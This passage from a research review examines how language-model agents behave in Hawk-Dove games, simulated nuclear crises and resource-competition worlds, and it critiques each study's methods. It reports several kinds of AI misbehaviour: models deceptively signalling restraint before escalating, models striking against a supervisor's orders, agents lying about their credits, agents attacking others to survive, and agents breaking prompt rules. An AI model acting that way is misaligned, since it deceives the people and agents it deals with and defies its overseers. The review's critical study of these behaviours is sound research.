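| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 94% | 53% | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 99% | 24% | 11% |

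(With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of its decisions at a multiplier of 2, where the game gives no reason to favour either action, but rarely used it when its own prize was larger. Nemotron used it almost every time, but with the wrong probabilities. As Column at a multiplier of 8, it chose Left in 31% of its replies, compared with 12.5% at equilibrium. A tool can help a model carry out a mix, but the model still has to use it and set the right probabilities.

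*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) studied the decision to randomize separately from the ability to do so. Two players each had seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players raced a horse they had not yet used, and the faster horse won a point. Against an opponent who picks horses at random, every order of horses earns the same average score, so it is an equilibrium for both players to pick at random. Before each move, the system offered the model a randomly selected horse, which it could use or ignore.

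GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, which Yang classed as weaker models, mostly followed their own patterns even when the prompt said that random choice was the equilibrium. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to use the random suggestions when they were given the same information and their opponent was also strong. They were less random against weaker opponents, which makes sense because a predictable opponent can be exploited. The result is hard to interpret because a model that uses a random suggestion after reading that random choice is optimal may be following a hint rather than reasoning about the game.

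Even perfect private randomization leads to fights. With V = 4 and C = 10, two agents that each draw their own number and play Hawk 40% of the time fight in 16% of meetings. If they could see the same number, they could agree that only player 1 plays Hawk when it is below one-half and only player 2 does otherwise. They would then never fight, much like the people in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment who received matching recommendations.

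### Pooled rates and rates for each prompt

At a multiplier of 2, Row's two actions are symmetric in Foster's game, and in equilibrium Row chooses each 50% of the time. Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the first-listed option in all 1,440 replies. It still matched the equilibrium by choosing Top in 50.0% of them, because half the prompts listed Top first and the other half listed Bottom first. The other five models chose the first-listed option in at least 96% of their replies.

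Shuffling the options is still good practice, but it can make a fixed habit look like a mixed strategy, and a pooled Hawk rate can't show the difference.

Suppose three models play Hawk-Dove with V = 4 and C = 10. Each answers five wordings of the prompt 20 times. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Hawk replies out of 20 for each wording | Pooled Hawk rate | Fights between two copies given the same wording | Average payoff per copy |
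|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 6, 10, 7, 8 | 40% | 15% | 1.2 |
| B | 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| C | 15, 11, 8, 4, 2 | 40% | 21% | 1.0 |

All three models match the baseline exactly, but only model A behaves like a player at the mixed equilibrium. B never randomizes. C randomizes, but its Hawk rate depends heavily on the wording.

The estimate of how often two copies would fight is the share of pairs of separate replies to the same wording in which both are Hawk. With x Hawks in 20 replies, this share is x(x − 1)/380, so A's first wording gives 9 × 8/380, or 19%. The table averages the share over the five wordings. Two Doves earn 2 each, and a fight lowers each player's payoff by 5 on average, so a copy's average payoff is 2 minus 5 times the share of fights.

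In general, the share of fights is the square of the pooled Hawk rate plus the variance of the true Hawk rates across wordings. This share is lowest (16% in this example) when the Hawk rate is the same for every wording.

With only 20 replies per wording, the rates will vary somewhat by chance. A chi-square test gives the probability of seeing differences at least this large if every wording had the same true rate. That probability is about 70% for A and about 1 in 8,000 for C. When Foster's open-weight models answered immediately, the test found statistically significant differences between the 12 prompt versions in 35 of 36 cases at multipliers of 4 and 8.

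B's pooled rate also depends on which wordings the experimenter chose. Without the first wording, it falls from 40% to 25%. A small table with the number of Hawks and valid replies for each wording lets readers see this.

### Predictable play in Hawk-Dove

Two copies of B that receive the same prompt always make the same choice, as identical copies normally do at a temperature of zero. Foster's results suggest that such agreement could also be common at ordinary temperatures. Without the tool, two replies from the same model to the same Row prompt agreed at least 90% of the time on average, except for Gemini at a multiplier of 4. At equilibrium they would agree half the time. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for making different choices, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible result.

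An opponent can also exploit a predictable Dove. With V = 4 and C = 10, a player who knows that a model always gives way can play Hawk and earn 4 per meeting, compared with 1.2 at the mixed equilibrium, while the model gets nothing. If the model played Hawk 40% of the time instead, the opponent would earn 1.2 from either action and couldn't gain by learning the model's habits. A few encounters may be enough to learn the habits of a model that always gives the same answer to a certain kind of prompt. Foster points out that an opponent could then use experience against one copy to exploit every other copy used in a similar way.

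In matching pennies, an opponent who can predict a player's choice can always use that against it. In Hawk-Dove, predictability can help a Hawk, because an opponent who knows that a model will fight does best to give way, and the model then takes the whole prize. Being predictable hurts a Hawk only when it meets another Hawk or an opponent who doesn't know what to expect. A selfish user therefore has some reason to prefer an agent with a reputation for never backing down, although two such agents would fight every time they met.

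One reply is that individual agents don't need to randomize if the population is varied. A population with 40% fixed Hawks has as many fights as one in which every agent plays Hawk 40% of the time, and an opponent that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces can't exploit either kind.

This works if agents meet at random, can't tell in advance which type they are facing, and include roughly the right share of Hawks. The Granite models' opposite choices in Chicken suggest that agents built on different models might vary enough. But when playing as Row at a multiplier of 8, all six of Foster's models overwhelmingly chose the same action. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that pairs of different models gave the same answer 37% of the time when they had no incentive to match, compared with 14% for people. Pairs that gave similar answers without incentives also tended to do so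 when rewarded for differing.

Nothing keeps the share of Hawks among AI agents at 40% either. In the biological model, Hawks leave fewer offspring than Doves when their share rises above that level, which brings the share back down. But people may choose an AI agent because it is cheap or writes good code, regardless of how it behaves in a conflict. If a model that always plays Hawk grew from 40% to 70% of all agents, and the rest always played Dove, the share of meetings that end in a fight would rise from 16% to 49%.

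Differences between prompts can also create variety among copies of one model. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions as people with different backgrounds. Randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the person's description brought the pooled answers closer to those of real respondents, reducing the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Agents working for different users will also have different prompts, but two agents in the same dispute may both see the details that determine the choice.

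How often two copies of a model fight, and so their average payoff, can depend very much on whether their prompts vary independently. Suppose a model always picks the first-listed option, and the experimenter shuffles Hawk and Dove before each game, so each copy plays Hawk 50% of the time. If both copies see the same order, they fight in half the games and average −0.5. If the experimenter shuffles the options separately for each copy, they fight in a quarter of the games and average 0.75.

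## Escalation in simulated crises and wargames

A one-shot Hawk-Dove game ends once both players have chosen. In a wargame, players act as states or commanders in an invented conflict. They can threaten before they act, escalate gradually, and respond to their rival's earlier moves.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential early experiment by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). Eight copies of a language model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only one without training on human feedback, escalated most. Even so, peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, according to *AI Researchers Must Help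 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), they found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' responses.

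### A nuclear crisis with 30 options

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted the other's next action. Each then chose an action and a public signal of what it intended to do, and the two didn't have to match. Neither saw the other's choices until both had committed. The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options and saw each option's description but not its number.

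| Part of the ladder | Options | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, symbolic gesture of restraint |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| Conventional escalation | 11 | 3 to 100 | Formal protest, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Nuclear signalling, weapons test, limited nuclear use |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, threat to destroy cities |
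| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

In Payne's game, the side that takes the higher action on a turn gains territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of 5 points wins. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but casualties don't affect the score. The game resembles the graded contest that Maynard Smith and Parker solved, in which the animal willing to go further wins. Unlike two Doves, who share the prize in Hawk-Dove, two restrained leaders save their forces but gain no territory.

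The next table shows how often each model reached each level. Each percentage is out of 14, because a model's game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | Strategic war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

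Claude made strategic threats in nine cases and GPT-5.2 in five, a difference that chance could easily produce.

In 95% of games, at least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne describes as tactical nuclear use. But the options at 850 and 950 are threats, and Payne notes three cases where a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. A game could therefore count towards the 95% without a nuclear attack.

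No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of the time). Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The scoring may be a simpler explanation for why the models avoided concessions. Concessions have the lowest values on the ladder, so a leader who makes one loses territory to any rival who doesn't, and no rule rewards a compromise. The scenarios also include warnings against backing down, and in one of them, backing down causes allies to defect. A person trying to win would have good reason to avoid the same options. To test whether models are unwilling to concede, an experimenter could add a settlement that leaves both sides better off than continued fighting.

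### Escalation by accident

Some of the escalation was accidental. When a model took an action at 125 or above, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The probability was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The program told only the model whose action it had replaced. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

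Two of the three strategic nuclear wars were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning (950) in one game and several tactical strikes (725) in another, and the accident rule raised both to strategic war (1000). Only Gemini chose strategic war. Its scenario included a warning of an imminent enemy attack and a statement that success required "decisive nuclear action".

A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that both accidental wars ended the game immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to respond to the discovery that the escalation was unintended. It also criticizes Payne for writing that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000" when his paper attributes both cases to accidents. The same mistake appears in some of the paper's footnotes.

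The objection is correct about strategic war. If the table counted only deliberate choices and not accidents, GPT-5.2's figure in the last column would be 0%. But GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes in one of those games, so it wouldn't look peaceful even without the accidents.

Accidents may also have inflated the figures for tactical use. An accidental escalation of three steps is enough to turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons (175) into a nuclear strike (450), and Payne doesn't separate chosen from accidental strikes at that level. An accident could also affect later turns, because the opponent saw only the more severe action. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompt suggested that models consider doing so.

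Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that such experiments have produced alarming headlines. For example, Tom's Hardware ran *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, with a headline that also said the models "launched strategic strikes three times". Payne's own summary for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), more accurately reports that strategic bombing happened a couple of times by accident and once by choice.

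### Signals, reputation and deadlines

Actions matched signals 72% of the time for Claude, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini, counting a difference of less than about 50 points as a match. When they didn't match, Claude more often acted more severely than it had announced, while GPT-5.2 more often acted less severely.

Payne argues that Claude built trust when the stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Its signals matched 84% of its actions below 200 on the escalation ladder, but 70% of actions between 200 and 500 were more severe than announced, as were 60% of those above 500. The ladder's spacing may explain part of this pattern. Most conventional options are about 10 points apart, so an action can be several steps above the signal and still match, but between 175 and 950 every step is at least 75 points. Grouping results by the action taken also makes severe actions more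 likely to exceed their signals, even if a model overshoots and undershoots its signals equally often.

Claude's written reasoning is better evidence of deception. Before one nuclear escalation, it wrote that its rival probably expected restraint and that a dramatic escalation "exploits that miscalculation".

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns |
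|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or above | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |

Payne suggests that training on human feedback gives GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat can overcome. He acknowledges that he can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training details.

The scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. One called for decisive nuclear action, and in another "all options must be considered" because the regime might not survive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The clearest example of a deadline effect is a race for mineral deposits, which ended after 15 turns and didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, reasoned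 that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

The payoffs could explain this without any change in GPT-5.2's attitude to conflict. While a game continues, a leader who gives way can hope to recover later. On the last turn, a leader who is behind and gives way is certain to lose, so escalation may be the only way to win. In Hawk-Dove terms, the payoff for playing Dove against a Hawk has fallen to or below the payoff when both sides play Hawk, which is normally the worst outcome.

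GPT-5.2's earlier restraint also misled its opponents. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often not carried out its threats and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes that turn.

Threats rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and weapons tests. After actions at 450 or above, they de-escalated 18% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 14% (4 of 28) according to its appendix. Payne's summary and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply the 25% figure to nuclear use, which overstates how often nuclear use led opponents to de-escalate. A credible threat should make a Hawk-Dove player give way, but giving way in Payne's game loses territory, so threats don't have the same effect there.

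Payne also compares the games in which models played themselves. Claude's game ended in a knockout on turn 7, while GPT-5.2's lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. But each model played itself only once, and in a different scenario, so the difference could be due to either the models or the scenarios.

### Repeated answers to the same nuclear question

These games are too few to show how consistently a model escalates. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models every question five times and collected about 380,000 responses. Each question is one multiple-choice decision with no later turns. Unlike the Chicken stories by Cobben and colleagues, the scenarios have no underlying payoffs, so the answers can't be compared with an equilibrium.

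International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, the model recommends whether a state should escalate and, if so, whether it should threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The other 75 are divided equally among arms control, intervention against another country's nuclear programme, and the decision whether to seek nuclear weapons.

In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

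Payne's figures for nuclear use look far higher partly because they count games rather than decisions. A model that reaches 450 once in a 16-turn game counts as having crossed the nuclear threshold in that game, even if its other 15 actions were mild. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at 450 or above before a game's last turn, out of about 650 actions in all. Even if both sides also reached 450 on the last turn of every game, such actions would make up only 11% of the total.

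All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run could therefore be quite misleading. Consistent models weren't necessarily more restrained, since Gemini also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model (1.9%).

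Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the seven other models. In the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was against it.

Some escalation prompts included two extra sentences, one about the situation's threat to the state's survival and one about a possible nuclear strike. When the possible strike was strategic, the share of nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. When the strike was tactical, only DeepSeek's share rose significantly, by 5.4 points. The two sentences always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

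The choice of country made a bigger difference. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, with different models and general foreign policy questions, in which models were most aggressive on behalf of the United States and Britain. A model may be applying what it knows about a country's policies rather than a general attitude to conflict. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues reviewed, a quarter of the responses advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

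The language of the prompt can also affect escalation. According to Jensen and colleagues, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

### Changes that reduced escalation

Elbaum and Panter tested whether users could reduce escalation without retraining a model. They ran a small model, Mistral 7B, in the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, with ten simulations for each change. Actions scored from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

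| Change | Average escalation score per nation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A short summary of how escalation happens | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to reflect on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to reflect on de-escalation worked best, and it added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Both that instruction and the lowest temperature cut violent actions by more than 80%. With the instruction, nuclear actions fell to zero from an average of 0.08 per nation in each simulation. Across eight nations and ten simulations, that average amounts to about six nuclear actions, which is too few to show that the instruction would reliably prevent them.

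Lowering the temperature makes a model's unlikely actions rarer, so it should reduce escalation only if the model's most likely action is fairly peaceful. If a model already favours attack, as some did in the experiment described below, a lower temperature could make attacks more frequent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are encouraging, but they come from one model in one scenario and don't show whether the nations still achieved their goals. A model that never escalated would score very well even if it lost every dispute. The experiment also didn't include a deadline like the ones under which GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint.

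### More players, a known ending and messages

Payne's scenarios changed several things at once, whereas Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changed one feature at a time in a much simpler game. In each period, each of two copies of a model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. A game lasted at most ten periods, but normally the models didn't know this. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played each version 20 times.

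The payoffs are ordered as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the worst outcome for a player is to do nothing while the other attacks. GPT-5 justified attacking by saying that it "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In Hawk-Dove, a player can get the worst payoff only by attacking. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to the fear of being attacked, which is largely absent from Hawk-Dove.

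The last column below uses the number of attackers in each war. Since the first attack ends the game, each agent can attack only once.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 62% |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents, unknown length, with public messages | 43% | 26% |

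A third agent would make war more likely even if each agent attacked as often as before, because one attack is enough to start a war. But each agent was also more likely to attack. Claude Sonnet never went to war in two-agent games of unknown length. With three agents, it went to war in 30% of games of unknown length and in every game when it knew there were ten periods.

When players know which period is last, they have a reason to attack in it, because restraint can no longer earn future cooperation. If both expect that, they also have a reason to attack in the period before, and so on back to the start. Some models wrote out this argument, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. The argument doesn't hold in Hawk-Dove, because attacking in the last period isn't always the better choice.

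Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, but most of the reduction in wars happened before any agent had read a message. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was sent, and almost all of the wars began in the first period (51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them). Even without messages, only one war began later, so messages could hardly have reduced later wars. The models may have attacked less because they expected to be able to communicate, or because the mention of messages made the game seem more cooperative.

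In the two-agent version without messages, 51% of the models' private reasoning entries argued for cooperation because the game might continue, and 28% argued for attacking as a precaution. These percentages mostly describe how one peaceful model, Claude Sonnet, reasoned. Each agent wrote an entry in every period, so a peaceful game produced 20 entries and a war in the first period produced only two. The 28 peaceful games supplied about 84% of all entries, and 20 of those games were Claude Sonnet's.

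### From a crisis to a Hawk rate

It isn't clear how high on an escalation ladder an action must be to count as Hawk. If every action above the status quo counts, the combined Hawk rate in Payne's games was 93%. If only actions at 450 or above count, it was between 4% and 11%. The lower threshold puts a formal protest in the same category as an attack on a city, while the higher one excludes everything below a nuclear strike.

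Players in a crisis can also revise their beliefs about their opponent. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponent's escalation were too low by 43 points on average, and Gemini's were too high by 55. GPT-5.2 may have held back partly because it expected restraint, and Gemini may have escalated partly because it expected an attack. An agent's Hawk rate in a one-shot game also depends on its beliefs about its opponent, but the agent has no earlier moves to base them on.

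The assigned role also influences a model's choices, and a bare payoff matrix leaves it out. A model playing a national leader is responsible for the security of the state and its allies, so giving way could mean failing at its task. Payne's prompts also described one leader as cautious and intellectual, and the other as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", but some of Gemini's remarks about using its unpredictable reputation repeat the description of the leader it was playing. Claude made a similar remark in the same role. Payne says the models' styles persisted whichever side they played, which suggests that the descriptions don't explain everything.

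None of these experiments can show how a model would behave with real authority over weapons, because a model may treat a simulated strike, which kills nobody, as a move in a game. The same limitation applies to the simulations described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, in which some of 12 later models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

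A model is more likely to advise officials than to command weapons, so its influence would depend on whether they questioned its advice, asked for other options or ignored it. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how people and models make such decisions together, which neither their benchmark nor the wargames tested.

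## Contests among agents that act in an environment

In the wargames, models picked each move from a written list. Other researchers put agents in a simulated world where they walk around, gather food and use tools, and where a fight starts only if one agent attacks another. These agents' earlier actions affect what happens to them later. They can often stay out of a contest, which a Hawk-Dove player can't do. But the designers of such worlds rarely specify the four payoffs of a Hawk-Dove game, and without them there is no equilibrium rate to compare the agents' attack rate with.

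### Hawk and Dove as things to collect

Chicken in the Matrix is an exception because it has a payoff matrix. It belongs to Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of test environments for groups of learning agents. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) describes how it works. Agents move around a map and pick up resources, and any agent can start an encounter by hitting another with a beam. The matrix then determines both agents' rewards. The more an agent has of one kind of resource, the more likely it is to play the matching action. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), red resources correspond to Hawk and green ones to Dove.

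An agent can therefore play a mixed strategy without having to randomize. If the probabilities are proportional to the counts, an agent with two red resources and three green ones plays Hawk 40% of the time. An experimenter can calculate the baseline from the matrix and compare it with the resources each agent is carrying when an encounter starts.

That baseline assumes that opponents meet at random and choose without seeing each other, and neither is true here. One scenario in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) has some bots that mostly play Hawk and others that mostly play Dove. The agents being tested have to watch what each bot collects, then either play Dove against the Hawks or avoid them.

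An agent that avoids every Hawk meets only Doves, so it should always play Hawk. This cautious agent never fights, yet it has the highest possible Hawk rate. An agent that avoids all encounters has no Hawk rate, because it never plays either strategy.

How often an agent should play Hawk also depends on the bots' memory. In one scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0*, each bot plays Dove until it has met Hawk a certain number of times, then plays Hawk for the rest of the episode. An agent scores highest by playing Hawk against each bot up to that limit and Dove afterwards.

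### Estimating payoffs from play

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, showed how to estimate a payoff matrix for an environment that isn't defined by one. In their Gathering game, two small neural networks learn by trial and error to collect apples worth 1 point each. Either player can also fire a beam. Hits earn no points, but two of them remove a player from the game for a set time. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often players fired while both were in the game.

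The experiment varied scarcity by changing how quickly the apples grew back. After 40 million steps of training, players fired more when apples were scarce. When apples are very plentiful, one player can't pick them all, so there is nothing to gain from driving the other away.

They also varied how long a player stayed out after being hit, which they call the cost of conflict. Longer absences led to more attacks, whereas a higher C makes Hawk less common in the Hawk-Dove equilibrium. The results differ because C is a loss the attacker risks if the opponent fights back, while the absence is a loss for the victim. A longer absence raises T, because the attacker has the apples to itself for longer, and lowers S, the victim's payoff. Both changes make attacking more attractive.

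Leibo and colleagues estimated the payoffs by classing players trained with plentiful apples and short absences as peaceful, and players trained with scarce apples and long absences as aggressive. They then paired the types in every combination and averaged each type's scores in each pairing. The four averages are estimates of T, R, S and P, so the general formula for the baseline applies.

Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A player who never fires at an aggressive rival gets no such time. The payoff for mutual aggression (P) is therefore greater than the payoff for cooperating with an aggressor (S), and a selfish player should always choose the aggressive policy. Some versions of the other game, Wolfpack, had Chicken payoffs, but "defecting" there means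 hunting alone instead of with a partner, which isn't an attack.

Even if the payoffs were those of Chicken, the baseline would be the probability that a player follows the aggressive policy for a whole episode. That probability can't be compared with how often a player fires, because even an aggressive player has to move and pick apples.

Skill affects the attack rate too. Agents with larger networks fired more often in Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning to aim at a rival. A low attack rate may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a preference for peace.

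### Attacks between starving agents

If the program lets language models attack by naming a target, they don't need to learn to aim. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for resources. Each agent uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can share energy with nearby agents or, in the prompt's words, "attack and kill" them to take theirs.

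In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food. In some trials, the prompt included the extra sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows the proportion of trials with an attack and the proportion with sharing.

| Model | Attack | Attack, with "game" sentence | Sharing | Sharing, with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
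| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text describes the opposite effect of the "game" sentence from the one in its table.)

The percentages and standard deviations in the paper fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's lower attack rate when the prompt called the situation a game may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But one sentence can change a model's choices for many reasons, as the experiments on names and stories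 showed. The paper's abstract links attack rates above 80% to the "strongest models", although only GPT-4o reached that level and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

These trials have no V/C baseline. The prize is roughly the victim's 20 units, enough to keep the attacker alive for about 20 more steps, but the prompt states no cost or risk to the attacker and doesn't specify what happens if both agents attack at once. The prompt describes an attack as a killing, yet one agent mentions in its reasoning that it had survived an earlier attack.

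The prompt also gives the agents no goal. If attacking carries no penalty and giving way means starving sooner, an agent trying to live as long as possible should always attack. By that standard, GPT-4o attacked at close to the expected rate, and the peaceful models were the exceptions. They may have put less weight on their own survival, or more on the other agent's.

Experimenters could create a baseline by stating a goal, such as surviving as many steps as possible, and specifying an injury for the loser of a fight. They could then estimate the payoffs as Leibo and colleagues did, by telling some agents always to attack and others never to attack. Steps survived would be a better unit of payoff than energy, because 20 units of energy matter far more to a starving agent than to one with 300.

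Masumori and Ikegami also ran a larger world with food and up to 60 agents, where only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked. This world differed from the two-agent trials in more than scarcity, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses graded levels of scarcity. Five agents share a fishery that ranges from abundant to unable to support them all, and they can exile one another. How readily they sacrificed others or themselves depended on scarcity and on a single sentence of framing. Having resources in reserve could make them much less willing to exile anyone.

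### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment, in which ten agents lived for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. The agents had to keep up their energy and could make rules by vote. The prompts prohibited theft, violence and arson, and the researchers counted every successful punch, theft or act of arson as a violation. Four worlds each used a different model, and a fifth mixed all four.

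| Model | Violations as a share of actions, own world | Violations as a share of actions, mixed world | Survivors in own world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0 of 10 |

Gemini's agents all survived despite their violence, while GPT-5-mini's all died although they were mostly peaceful. Agents in this world die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill an agent directly. IFLScience quotes the team's totals of 683 crimes in Gemini's world and 183 in about four days in Grok's, or roughly 46 a day in both.

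Grok's violation rate was about ten times lower in the mixed world than in the world where all ten agents were Grok. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding agents in the mixed world restrained it. Retaliation could also explain the difference, because one punch may provoke another when every agent is Grok, and the count doesn't separate first punches from retaliatory ones.

Akkil and colleagues also argue that violation rates depend on the model rather than the agent's role. But two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed 216 of the 237 violations there, while the third committed only three. The results come from one representative run per world, and Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank.

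A violation count can miss other ways of competing. Claude's agents never punched or stole in their own world, but they had the most verified cases of deception. In 18 cases, an agent that still had credits claimed to have none left and asked others for some.

The worlds were not designed to differ in scarcity or the cost of a fight, so the results can't show whether agents respond to V/C. Every attack also broke a rule, unlike choosing Hawk in a payoff game, so the count measures obedience as well as aggression.

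### Restraint when others keep taking

Agents can also take a resource without attacking anyone. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in two games for five agents. In the first, the agents share an orchard where a picked apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. Every team stripped the orchard before the end of each trial, but a team of five Claude agents kept it productive much longer than the others by waiting for apples to regrow. When a single Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped waiting and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

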